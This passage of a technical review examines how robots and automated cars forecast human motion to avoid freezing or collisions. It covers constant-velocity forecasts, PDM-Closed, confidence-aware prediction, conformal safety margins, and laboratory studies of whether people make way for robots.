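- One distracted person crossed the space and then quickly turned back (10 trials per version).

The researchers measured the robot's smallest distance from anyone and its time to the goal. With 20 samples, S-GAN had the lowest forecasting error in every condition. Among cooperative people, for example, its error was 0.26 metres, against 0.39 for constant velocity. Yet the versions of the robot showed no statistically significant difference in distance or time. In an earlier simulation, constant velocity was more accurate because the simulated people mostly walked in straight lines, and again no version navigated clearly better.

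These results show that a better accuracy score doesn't guarantee better navigation, but they don't show that the forecasts are equally good. With 10 trials per version, a standard test will reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The accuracy gap may also be partly an artefact, because the paper's charts for recordings and simulations count only the best of the 20 samples, and a controller can't know in advance which sample that is. With a single sample, S-GAN was less accurate than constant velocity in two of the three conditions. Poddar and colleagues add that S-GAN predicts the robot's path along with everyone else's, so its forecast may be wrong once the controller takes a different path. Participants also said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with S-GAN, a difference that neither measure captured.

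The controller's design matters more for freezing. It planned only one second ahead, so a constant-velocity forecast had little time to become inaccurate. The published description also lists ten options, none of which is to stand still, and a robot that always has to move can't freeze by stopping, whatever its forecast.

Newer networks have weakened the objection about delay. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) used a network with 5,800 parameters that produces a forecast in less than 10 milliseconds. They tested a delivery robot in scripted encounters with one to three pedestrians, ten using this forecast and ten using a constant-velocity forecast. The robot kept farther away from people with the learned forecast, at least 0.50 metres instead of 0.31 with one pedestrian and 0.26 instead of 0.19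 with three. With one pedestrian it was also faster, taking 14.8 seconds instead of 18.8, and in one of those encounters the constant-velocity version halted abruptly. With two or three pedestrians, the learned forecast made the robot slower, by about five and three seconds respectively. Each comparison used only three or four runs per forecast, so this is much weaker evidence than the 80-person study of 2026 discussed later.

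### How PDM-Closed drives

The best-known success of this approach is in driving, despite cars' long stopping distances. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written rules. They added a learned component that left the planner's immediate actions unchanged, and the combination won a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recorded traffic into short simulations.

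PDM-Closed first finds the centre line of the lanes along its route. It then gives every car and pedestrian a constant-velocity forecast for the next eight seconds. To generate possible manoeuvres it uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $a$ its maximum acceleration, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired distance. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. Suppose a car with $a = 1$ metre per second squared and $\delta = 4$ is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a target speed of 15 and a desired distance of 10 metres. It accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared if the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, and slows at 0.2 if that vehicle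 is only 10 metres away.

Dauner and colleagues found that a single target speed would make the car aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others, so PDM-Closed runs the formula with five targets, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It combines each target with three positions, either on the centre line, a metre to its left or a metre to its right. It then simulates how the car would carry out each of the 15 proposals over four seconds, including errors in steering, and scores them for progress, comfort, traffic rules and collisions with the forecast positions of others. The planner drives the best proposal, or makes an emergency stop if that proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds. The whole calculation takes about 0.09 seconds.

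Even a crude forecast contributes a good deal to the planner's performance. When Dauner and colleagues removed it, the planner's score in simulations with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 86 out of 100. Removing the choice of speeds or the sideways positions lowered the score less.

But PDM-Closed avoids most of the situations in which other drivers' reactions matter. It never changes lanes, partly because its attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it in harder scenes, where it stopped behind obstacles in its lane. It overtook a parked car in only one of ten scenes, the one without oncoming traffic. Despite constant replanning, it also did worse than the plain IDM when pedestrians crossed the road unexpectedly, which the study attributes to its comparing speeds over only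 the next two seconds.

### Ways to avoid freezing without modelling cooperation

A robot that can't count on people to make room can try to avoid places where it would need them to. Frozone, by Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, does this with straight-line forecasts. It picks out pedestrians who are likely to block the robot, such as those crossing towards its path or walking more slowly than it does. It then predicts where each will be after a short interval, assuming they walk at up to 1.3 metres per second, and slower where they have little space ahead. The zone to avoid is the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all of these positions. If the robot is about to enter the zone close to a pedestrian, it makes the smaller of two turns, either just enough to clear the zone or towards the nearest pedestrian's current position, so that it passes behind them as they walk on.

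In simulation, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. Three other planners froze every time, while Frozone never did. The result is clear, but it covers only a single pedestrian with open floor on both sides. The crowd tests measured how often the robot reached the goal without a collision, not how often it froze. In a corridor with 15 people, Frozone succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 40% for the dynamic window approach. The two were level in both scenes with randomly moving people. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that Frozone can't prevent all freezing without human cooperation. Above one person per square metre, it hands control to another planner.

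*HiCrowd* avoids the same trouble by having the robot follow people who are moving towards its goal. Oncoming pedestrians have already made room for those people, so the robot benefits from cooperation without having to predict it, as long as someone is heading in the same direction.

In dense crowds, Frozone hands over to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network learns from rewards and penalties over many simulated attempts. The network receives sensor readings and the direction of the goal, and directly outputs a velocity. Fan and colleagues used the same kind of policy and added a routine for when the robot loses track of its own position, which happens easily when people block its view of the walls. They compared this system with a conventional planner in three simulated scenes, counting a robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres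 per second for ten seconds. The share of frozen runs was 65% with the conventional planner and 3% with their system in a corridor, 82% and 12% in a supermarket, and 84% and 28% in an airport.

Without the extra routine, the policy froze even less often, in only 5% of airport runs, but the robot got lost in 71%. Each run counted as lost, frozen or successful, so a robot that was already lost could not add to the frozen total. The complete system got lost about as often as the conventional planner, so its freezing rate is the fairer one to compare with the planner's.

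The simulated crowd affects what such a policy learns about people. If the simulated people always make way, the policy may learn to push through. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) prevents this by making the pedestrians unable to perceive the robot, and Li and Garcke do the same. But then no one steps aside for the robot during training, so the training data reintroduce the independence assumption. The policy may also learn to go around the crowd altogether. Li and Garcke found that their robot had left the workspace to do so in about 20% of its successful runs on a common benchmark without walls.

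Another way to keep a robot from freezing is to let it come closer to people. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* reduces the penalty for closeness as the crowd around the robot gets denser. Its policy was trained among 11 to 16 simulated people in a space of three by three metres, then tested with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. The robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, but only 86% of runs were free of collisions. These results are impressive at such a density, but that collision rate would hardly be acceptable in a hospital corridor.

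How far ahead the planner looks, called the planning horizon, also affects freezing. A long horizon lets uncertainty build up, while a short one makes the robot react late. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to choose the horizon at every step. The planner then assumes each pedestrian will keep their current velocity over that horizon. A second network labels each pedestrian as cooperative or not, and the robot stays farther from the uncooperative ones.

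In simulations with 20 pedestrians, this robot ran out of time in 0.8% of runs, compared with 5% to 8% for the best competing method. Its success rate was 88% when nobody cooperated and 96% when half did. But it intruded more, spending 20% to 26% of its time within someone's safety distance, about twice as much as the competing method. When nobody cooperated, it also collided slightly more often, in 11.6% of runs against 10.0%. The robot forecasts simple paths but still estimates who will make way, and Shi and colleagues have not yet published tests that separate the effect of the horizon from that of the labels. The results therefore only partly support the case for simple forecasts.

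### Where replanning should still stall

Trautman argues that even an exact forecast can freeze a robot if it leaves out how people react to the robot. Replanning partly solves this problem. Once two people in the corridor begin to part, a constant-velocity forecast extends their sideways movement and predicts an opening, which the planner can use without modeling cooperation. But people part because the robot is approaching, so the robot has to keep approaching until they move.

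Whether simple forecasts and fast replanning are enough depends on the planning horizon. Suppose people walk at 1.3 metres per second, the robot moves towards them at 0.8, and they start to make way when it is 4 metres off. The distance closes at 2.1 metres per second, so a planner that looks $H$ seconds ahead detects the blockage at $2.1H$ metres. With a horizon of 1.5 seconds, that is about 3.2 metres, when the people are already moving apart. With a horizon of three seconds, it is 6.3 metres, and the robot stops before anyone has reacted. If people don't make way for a stationary robot, it stays there until they have passed. The horizon can't be very short either, since this robot needs 0.8 seconds to brake. A horizon that works therefore relies on an unstated assumption about when people make way, and it may fail in a building where they do so later.

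Now suppose nobody makes way, and the robot has to cross a stream of people three metres wide. If crossing takes $T = 3$ seconds and people pass at random, $\lambda$ of them per second, the average wait for a long enough gap is

$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda T} - \lambda T - 1}{\lambda}.$$

At a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, this gives:

| People per square metre | People passing per second | Average wait |
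|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 second |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 seconds |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 15 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Nearly 3 minutes |

In the sparser streams, simple forecasts and a short wait are enough. But doubling the density from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the wait more than ten times as long, and replanning faster won't shorten it because it doesn't create gaps. The wait would be shorter than these figures in open spaces, where a robot can pause halfway or pass behind one person at a time, and where people walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps between groups.

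Narrow layouts remove those options. Simple forecasts should fail first in corridors with people coming the other way, at busy doorways, and wherever a group walks abreast from wall to wall, even if the average density is low. Dense traffic at the end of a merging lane is harder still. If every gap is shorter than the car, the way is already blocked, so a shorter forecast horizon doesn't help. Some drivers would make room once the car began to move over, but a constant-velocity forecast doesn't include that response, so it gives the planner no basis for starting the merge.

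## The view that the machine should track how far its human model can be trusted

A forecast of human motion can go wrong because it assumes constant velocity and people respond to the machine, or because it predicts a response and they respond differently. Adding detail to the model won't eliminate these errors, because somebody will always be looking for a lost key or avoiding a puddle that the sensors missed. Some researchers therefore keep an imperfect model and add a monitor that compares each new observation with the forecast. If the two disagree, the monitor widens the forecast so that the planner leaves more room. It doesn't have to identify the cause of the error, so it is useful even when engineers didn't foresee that cause.

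### A confidence parameter

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from the noisy-rational model, which has its roots in economics and cognitive science. It assumes that people usually choose the action that serves their goal best, and that worse actions become exponentially rarer the worse they are. For a person at position $x$, the probability of an action $u$ is

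$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

The value $Q(x,u)$ measures how well the action serves the goal. For a pedestrian, Fisac and colleagues set it to the negative of the total distance the person will walk if they start with that step, so a one-metre detour lowers it by 1. Most researchers call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. When $\beta$ is zero, the modelled person moves at random, and at high values they almost always take the shortest route.

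Fisac and colleagues interpret $\beta$ differently. A person who swerves is probably not irrational, and more likely has a reason that the model leaves out. They therefore treat $\beta$ as a measure of confidence in the model and estimate it from the person's movements. If $b(\beta)$ is the current probability of each confidence level, then after an action $u$ Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x; \beta')\, b(\beta')}.$$

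Suppose a person takes steps of one metre towards a distant goal. Each step can go straight ahead, diagonally to either side or directly sideways. A diagonal step adds about 0.3 metres to the walk and a sideways step adds 1 metre. With two confidence levels, 10 and 0.05, the model gives these probabilities:

| Next step | High confidence ($\beta = 10$) | Low confidence ($\beta = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
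| Straight ahead | 90.9% | 20.5% |
| Diagonal, each side | 4.5% | 20.2% |
| Sideways, each side | 0.004% | 19.5% |

The two levels start out equally probable. After two straight steps, the probability of the high level rises to 95%. A robot is about to pass on the person's left and would hit them only if they stepped directly left. The forecast probability of that step is 0.95%, just below the 1% limit that Fisac and colleagues set for their planner, so the robot goes ahead.

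The person then steps diagonally to get round a coffee spill that the robot can't detect. The probability of the high level falls to

$$\frac{0.952 \times 0.045}{0.952 \times 0.045 + 0.048 \times 0.202} \approx 0.81.$$

The forecast spreads out, and the chance of a step to the left rises to 3.6%. The planner rejects the path, so the robot has to slow down or swing wider. A second diagonal step would cut the probability of the high level to 50% and raise the chance of a step to the left to about 10%. Once the person is past the spill, two straight steps bring that chance back below 1%.

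A working system uses five to ten confidence levels and many more directions. It also lets the estimate drift back towards its starting point, so a recent swerve counts for more than an old one.

### Tests with pedestrians and cars

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated four-rotor drone. They compared a planner that inferred how much confidence to place in its model of the person with two that kept that confidence fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the model included, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that the model left out, the drone with inferred confidence almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. In a third setting, where people also walked to a goal that the model left out, distances were similar, but inferring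 confidence saved several seconds.

The drone with permanently low confidence had the widest forecast, yet it also came too close, perhaps because its risk limit was fixed. Within three seconds, someone walking at 1 metre per second could be anywhere in a circle of 28 square metres. If a forecast spread its probability evenly over that circle, any square half a metre wide would hold less than 1% of it, and the planner could rate every spot as safe. Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), describes a related effect: as the forecast extends farther ahead, a smaller share of the person's possible positions has a probability above the limit. A wider forecast therefore makes a robot more careful only if the risk limit suits it.

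The recordings have the usual drawback that people in them can't react. In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis and flew a real quadcopter near a pedestrian. When the pedestrian turned to avoid a spill, the drone made a small correction if it inferred how much to trust its model of the pedestrian. With confidence fixed high, it nearly collided with the pedestrian, and with confidence fixed low, it took a large detour. But the planning model limited the drone to 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the pedestrian's speed, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions of both.

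At driving speed, confidence tracking helps by catching prediction errors early. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes an automated car approaching a junction at 21 metres per second with the right of way. Another driver pulls out early, while the cars around that driver stay behind the stop line. Trajectron++, the network whose forecasts Tang and colleagues examined, predicted from the waiting cars that this one would wait too. The automated car detected the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line with confidence tracking, but only 5.83 metres before it without, and in that case it crashed despite braking as hard as it could. Stopping within 47.8 metres takes a hard but feasible deceleration of 4.6 metres per second squared, whereas stopping within 5.83 metres would take about 38. The case also shows that taking account of the surrounding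 traffic can cause a predictor to go wrong.

Crowds are harder, partly because small risks add up. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, extended the method to several people by forecasting each one separately. If $p_i$ is the chance of hitting person $i$, the chance of hitting at least one of $N$ people is approximately

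$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i).$$

If ten people each pose a 0.2% risk, the total is 2%, so a planner with a 1% limit would reject a path that would be acceptable with any one of them alone. In a demonstration with two drones and two people, the forecasts widened as the people walked around each other, and one drone waited until a person had passed. Bajcsy and colleagues' model leaves out how people affect one another, and they expect falling confidence to make up for this by widening the forecasts.

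In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people because the calculation was slow. Their version simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and produces 125 forecasts per second, about 300 times as fast as equivalent methods on an ordinary processor. They demonstrated it on a real robot among several people. This removes much of the delay, but the model still assumes that each person heads for a goal without regard to the robot.

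### Planning against every position a person could reach

Worst-case planning relies on the forward reachable set. For a person at $x$, this set contains every position they could occupy after a time $t$:

$$F(x,t) = \{x' : \text{some sequence of movements takes the person from } x \text{ to } x' \text{ in time } t\}.$$

For someone who can walk in any direction at speeds up to $v$, the reachable set after time $t$ is a filled circle of radius $vt$. A path that stays outside everyone's reachable set at every moment can't lead to a collision if nobody moves faster than the assumed speed.

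Such paths are rare indoors. The planning area in Fisac and colleagues' example is a square 3.66 metres wide. Someone in the middle, walking at 1 metre per second, can reach all of it except the corners within two seconds. If people stand at random positions with a density of $\rho$ per square metre, the share of the floor that nobody can reach is on average

$$e^{-\rho \pi (vt)^2}.$$

With one person per four square metres and a walking speed of 1 metre per second, this share is 46% after one second, 4% after two and less than 0.1% after three. The robot needs more than a single free point, so it runs out of room even sooner. Stopping doesn't meet the condition either, because people can walk into a stationary robot. Engineers usually accept that risk and let the robot stop, so this approach leads to freezing again in a crowd.

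Confidence tracking moves the forecast between the model's prediction and this worst case. Bajcsy shows that with a risk limit of zero, the region to avoid is the whole reachable set at any finite confidence level. With a realistic limit, the region covers more of the set as confidence falls. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework* (2019) also seeks a forecast between the two. According to Bajcsy's thesis, its method uses the model only to exclude very improbable actions, then guards against all the rest. This protects better against a wrong estimate of a person's goal than a forecast that weights every action by its probability. In the thesis's example, a robot that guarded against the full reachable set had to leave the area.

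### Drivers who respond

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines confidence tracking with a model of drivers who respond to the car. Its safety monitor runs alongside an ordinary planner and takes over the controls when a collision becomes hard to avoid. The traditional version of this monitor computes a backward reachable set, which contains every situation in which the other driver could force a collision despite the car's best steering and braking. This method is less restrictive than keeping clear of every position the driver could reach, because it accounts for the car's later reactions. But it still interrupts many safe merges, because it guards against drivers who aim for a crash.

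The new monitor uses the leader-follower game that Sadigh and colleagues applied to merging, but the human driver can be either leader or follower. At each step, it updates the probability of each combination of role and confidence level. It then drops any driver manoeuvre with a probability below 0.001 and computes the unsafe situations from the rest. If the driver fits neither role, confidence in both roles falls, all manoeuvres become about equally probable, and the monitor goes back to assuming the worst case.

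Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated encounters for each combination of driver, road and monitor. The table gives the average number of time steps per run in which the monitor took control:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, new monitor | Highway, worst case | Highway, new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
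| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision. The new monitor interfered much less with drivers who responded to the car and became almost as cautious as the old one with drivers who didn't.

Two further tests in the roundabout separate the effects of the confidence estimate and the interactive model. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate but kept the interactive model, the car collided with inattentive drivers in 25% of runs. When they kept the confidence estimate but used a model in which drivers ignore the car, there were no collisions, but the monitor took control for 24.7 steps per run with drivers willing to make room, slightly more than the worst-case monitor's 23.3. The drivers' cooperation counted as a failed forecast under this model, so confidence stayed low and the monitor guarded against everything the drivers might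 do.

The 4.7 figure is favourable because those simulated drivers followed the monitor's own model. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The new monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but it would still have interrupted some of the drivers.

### Safety margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin directly from the size of past errors. It works with any predictor and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, give the standard recipe. An engineer collects $n$ forecasts, measures how far each was from the person's actual position, and sorts the errors by size. For an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank

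$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine forecasts, each two seconds ahead, had errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 1.10 metres. For a failure rate of 20%, $k$ is 8, so the margin is the eighth error, 0.70 metres. If the next encounter comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among all ten errors. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth recorded error is therefore 80%. A 95% guarantee would require the tenth of nine errors, which doesn't exist, and takes at least 19 recordings.

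The planner adds the 0.7-metre margin to the space the robot and the person take up. If each is 0.6 metres across, their centres must stay 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3 metres apart. If the person is predicted to walk down the middle of a 3-metre corridor, the robot's centre can be at most 1.2 metres from theirs, so the robot has to wait. With a 70% guarantee, the margin shrinks to 0.5 metres and the robot fits.

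Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built such margins into a receding-horizon planner and illustrated it at a simulated intersection full of pedestrians. The guarantee is mathematical and holds even when the predictor is bad, because a bad predictor produces large margins. But it is an average over encounters. If four in five encounters happen in open halls and the rest in doorways, a margin that holds 90% of the time in halls and only 40% in doorways still meets the 80% target overall.

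### When the margin changes the errors

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the probability of a set of encounters doesn't depend on their order. A new encounter must therefore be statistically like the recorded ones. The "chicken-and-egg" problem breaks this condition because changing the robot's margin changes how people respond to it.

In the corridor, a robot with a 0.7-metre margin waits. People walk straight past it, as forecast, so recalibrating on new recordings might reduce the margin to 0.3 metres. The robot then drives on and people step aside by up to 0.7 metres, so the next recalibration brings the margin back to 0.7 metres and the robot waits again.

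Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margins during operation, widening them after misses and narrowing them after successes. Its guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate, and Huang and colleagues object that the robot would need to interact with people for a long time before the guarantee meant much. Misses could also cluster in the few crowded moments when they are most dangerous without violating the guarantee.

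Huang and colleagues generate the missing data in a simulator while the robot is driving. The planner first makes a plan as if the forecasts were exact. A simulator then models how people would respond to that plan, and the program measures how far they stray from the forecast. The planner uses the resulting margins to make a new plan, and the cycle repeats until plan and margins settle or the program reaches a limit. A penalty on large changes between plans helps prevent oscillation like that in the corridor. In simulated crowds, the method struck a good balance between efficiency, consideration for people and reliable margins. However, its simulated people follow ORCA, the avoidance rule that SICNav also used. The margins therefore depend on how well that rule describes real people, although conformal prediction was appealing because it needed no such model.

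*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* uses real responses and limits how much they can change from one round to the next. The robot carries out a plan repeatedly, and the program computes a margin $q_j$ from the errors. Before the next plan, the program adds an allowance for how people might react to the change:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + L \times (\text{largest change in the robot's commands}).$$

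The constant $L$ sets how far people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the robot's plan. Suppose $q_j$ is 0.5 metres and the robot's speed changes by at most 0.2 metres per second. If each change of 0.1 metres per second can shift a person's path by up to 0.15 metres, the path can shift by up to 0.3 metres, so the new margin is 0.8 metres. Adjusting the margin this way keeps the guarantee valid from one plan to the next, and the paper derives conditions under which the margins settle. The paper reports simulations of the method with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter.

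The method needs a first margin that is already safe, and it needs people to respond smoothly, which they often don't do at a doorway. If the robot arrives slightly earlier, the person may stop instead of walking through, and two seconds later be more than two metres from where they would have been. A value of $L$ large enough to cover such a jump gives margins that leave the robot nowhere to go.

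### How cooperation lowers confidence

Fisac and colleagues assume that people don't react to the robot, and they make the robot responsible for staying clear of people. They argue that this assumption does no harm, because people who do avoid the robot only make a collision less likely. This is a good argument about collisions but not about freezing, because people who make room for the robot can cause its planner to become more cautious.

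In the worked example, a diagonal step had the same effect whether the person moved towards the robot or away from it. Even a step to the right, which opened a gap for the robot, raised the forecast chance of a step to the left from 0.95% to 3.6%. Conformal margins have the same fault when they measure only the size of an error. If people step half a metre out of the robot's way, the forecast is wrong by half a metre, so the margin grows on every side, including the side facing the robot. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses ellipsoids, which can be longer in one direction than another. But an ellipse centred on the forecast is symmetrical, so a sidestep to the right also widens it on the left.

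Tian and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem because its model includes the possibility that drivers will yield. The confidence estimate controls how far the monitor relies on that model, but it couldn't have added that possibility. The estimate also depends on past behaviour, and someone who has walked normally up to a doorway has given little evidence of what they will do if the robot keeps going.

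A robot that stops gets no such evidence. Each time it stops in the corridor, the two people walk straight on, as the model predicted. The estimated confidence in the model therefore rises, even though the model omits the one response that would let the robot through.

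## Do people give way to machines?

Whether people make room for a robot that keeps going matters most for joint prediction, because it improves on simpler forecasts only if people help avoid collisions. The cafeteria study suggested that they do, but in a laboratory study of 80 people, published in January 2026, they seemed to help very little.

### Building towers around a robot

Stratton and colleagues ran the same study at the University of Michigan and at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Two participants at a time built towers of coloured blocks on six small tables around a square workspace, 3.5 metres on each side. The blocks each person needed lay on opposite sides, so the two kept crossing each other's path and the robot's. The robot drove between tables at up to 0.3 metres per second, and the researchers told participants that it was monitoring their progress. Each pair completed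 five trials of about three and a half minutes. Each trial used a different human model, but the rest of the controller stayed the same. Technical faults ruled out 8 of the 48 pairs, which left 20 pairs at each site for analysis.

The five models ranged from ignoring people to two kinds of joint prediction. One of these, a neural network called the Human Scene Transformer, treats the robot as one more pedestrian. The other, a cooperative planner called CoHAN, relies on both sides to share the avoiding equally. The average displacement error (ADE) of each forecast over 4.8 seconds was:

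| Human model | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant velocity was the most accurate at both sites. In Michigan, CoHAN did worse than the assumption that nobody would move.

Stratton and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts, meaning those with a lower ADE, went with lower productivity at both sites. They measured productivity as the rate at which the participants and the robot reached their goals. This could be because people who walk briskly reach more tables and are also harder to predict, rather than because good forecasts do harm. Lower errors also went with smoother human movement, as one would expect if people were moving more slowly in those trials.

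Team productivity was highest with the robot that ignored people. The robot's own progress counts for half of that measure, and it drove straight to its goals while people went around it. At 0.3 metres per second, it took nearly 12 seconds to cross the workspace, which a person at normal walking speed can cross in under three. People could therefore easily get out of its way, so this result is no reason to expect the same from a fast robot. Participants moved more smoothly around this version than around any other, and one commented that it was more predictable. However, participants reported more discomfort with it than with the Human Scene Transformer.

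The two joint predictions had mixed results. Teams were more productive with CoHAN than with the assumption that people stand still. But participants took less direct paths around it than around any other version, and reported more discomfort than with constant velocity. It also updated its plans only 8 times a second, compared with 50 for the simple forecasts, although this had seemed fast enough in pilot tests. The Human Scene Transformer received the most positive comments, and people moved more smoothly around it than with constant velocity, with no clear loss of productivity.

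The robot seems to have gained some of its efficiency by inconveniencing people. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took longer paths. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they reported more discomfort when its motion was fast and direct.

### Measuring who does the avoiding

CoHAN assumes that people will share the work of avoiding a collision, so Stratton and colleagues checked whether they did. The usual measures of safe navigation can't show this. In *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, Wenzel and Probst (2025) simulated a robot and a person walking straight at each other from 20 metres apart. When only one of them gave way, they passed 1.18 metres apart, whichever one it was. So a robot that forces people aside scores the same for clearance as one that moves aside for them.

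Wenzel and Probst proposed a measure called responsibility, which starts from a constant-velocity forecast of both parties. Let $r$ be their relative position, $v$ their relative velocity, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their radii, treating each as a circle. If neither changes course, the closest their centres will come is $d$, and the conflict between them is $c$:

$$d = \frac{|r \times v|}{|v|}, \qquad c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{s_1+s_2}\right).$$

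The conflict is 1 when they are heading directly for each other and 0 when they will just miss. At each moment, the program compares the actual conflict $c_t$ with what it would have been if party $i$ had kept its previous velocity, written $c_t^{(i)}$. Adding up the differences and dividing by the conflict at the start, $c_0$, gives that party's responsibility:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{c_0}\sum_t \left(c_t^{(i)} - c_t\right).$$

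Suppose a person and a robot are heading straight for each other, and their radii add up to a metre. The person turns slightly, so that their centres would now pass 0.3 metres apart. The conflict falls from 1 to 0.7, so the person's responsibility is 0.3. If the robot then turns far enough to miss the person, its responsibility is the remaining 0.7. A party that turns towards the other has negative responsibility.

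The averages from the tower-building study were:

| Site | Robot towards people | People towards robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

The robot did significantly more of the avoiding than people did at both sites. In Toulouse, people did about 12% of it. In Michigan, their changes of course made a collision slightly more likely on average. The figures are small partly because moments when no collision was likely count as zero.

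Stratton and colleagues conclude that people are less cooperative than many planners assume. The figures are good evidence against equal sharing, but weaker evidence that people refused to make room. The measure doesn't account for where anyone is going, so it counts every turn as a response to the other party. A participant who has finished at one table and turns to fetch the next block may turn towards the robot only because it is in that direction. And a participant who waits at a table until the robot has passed isn't counted as making room, because their velocity doesn't change while they stand still.

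Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, caution against reading the measure as a judgment of politeness. If a robot steers around a slow walker who hasn't noticed it, the walker's responsibility is zero, but nobody would call the walker rude. Their revised version separates avoidance from "engagement", meaning actions that make a conflict worse. An average of −0.041 combines the two, so it could describe people who hardly ever avoided the robot, or people who often avoided it but slightly more often turned towards it on their way to a table.

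The tracking system followed both participants, so the recordings could also show whether people treated the robot differently from how they treated each other. If they scored just as low towards each other, the low figures would reflect the task more than how people treat robots. Stratton and colleagues have not published that comparison.

### Why the cafeteria came out differently

The robot in Michigan was 33 centimetres wide and weighed 24.5 kilograms, while the one in Toulouse was 67 centimetres wide and weighed 227 kilograms. Participants in Michigan often ignored the robot and reached around it to place a block. It then got stuck near the table and blocked them again, which may be why they reported more discomfort than participants in Toulouse, although they worked faster. Cooperation also seems to have affected the forecasts. CoHAN's error was 0.56 metres larger in Michigan than in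 Toulouse, while the gap for the other models was 0.11 to 0.22 metres.

Size is a plausible explanation for the difference between the sites, but part of that difference may arise only because a wider robot is on a collision course with somebody more often. That leaves more conflict for either side to resolve, and both scores were higher in Toulouse. The participants in Michigan were also younger and lived in a different country.

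How people treat machines can depend on their country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had people play online games for small sums of money with either a human or an AI agent. In one game, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first got nothing. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated both alike. The study had no French participants, and the players did not share a physical space with their opponents, so it shows only that a result from one country may not hold in another.

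The speed cap, the crowding and the task were the same in Michigan and Toulouse, so they can't explain the difference between the sites, but they may explain the difference from the cafeteria. With two people in 12.25 square metres, the density was 0.16 people per square metre. In the sparsest cafeteria crowds, none of the three predictive planners had an unsafe run, and joint prediction helped only as the hall filled up. The tower builders nearly always had a way around a robot that moved at a quarter of walking speed, so they had little reason to make room for it, and it rarely needed the room.

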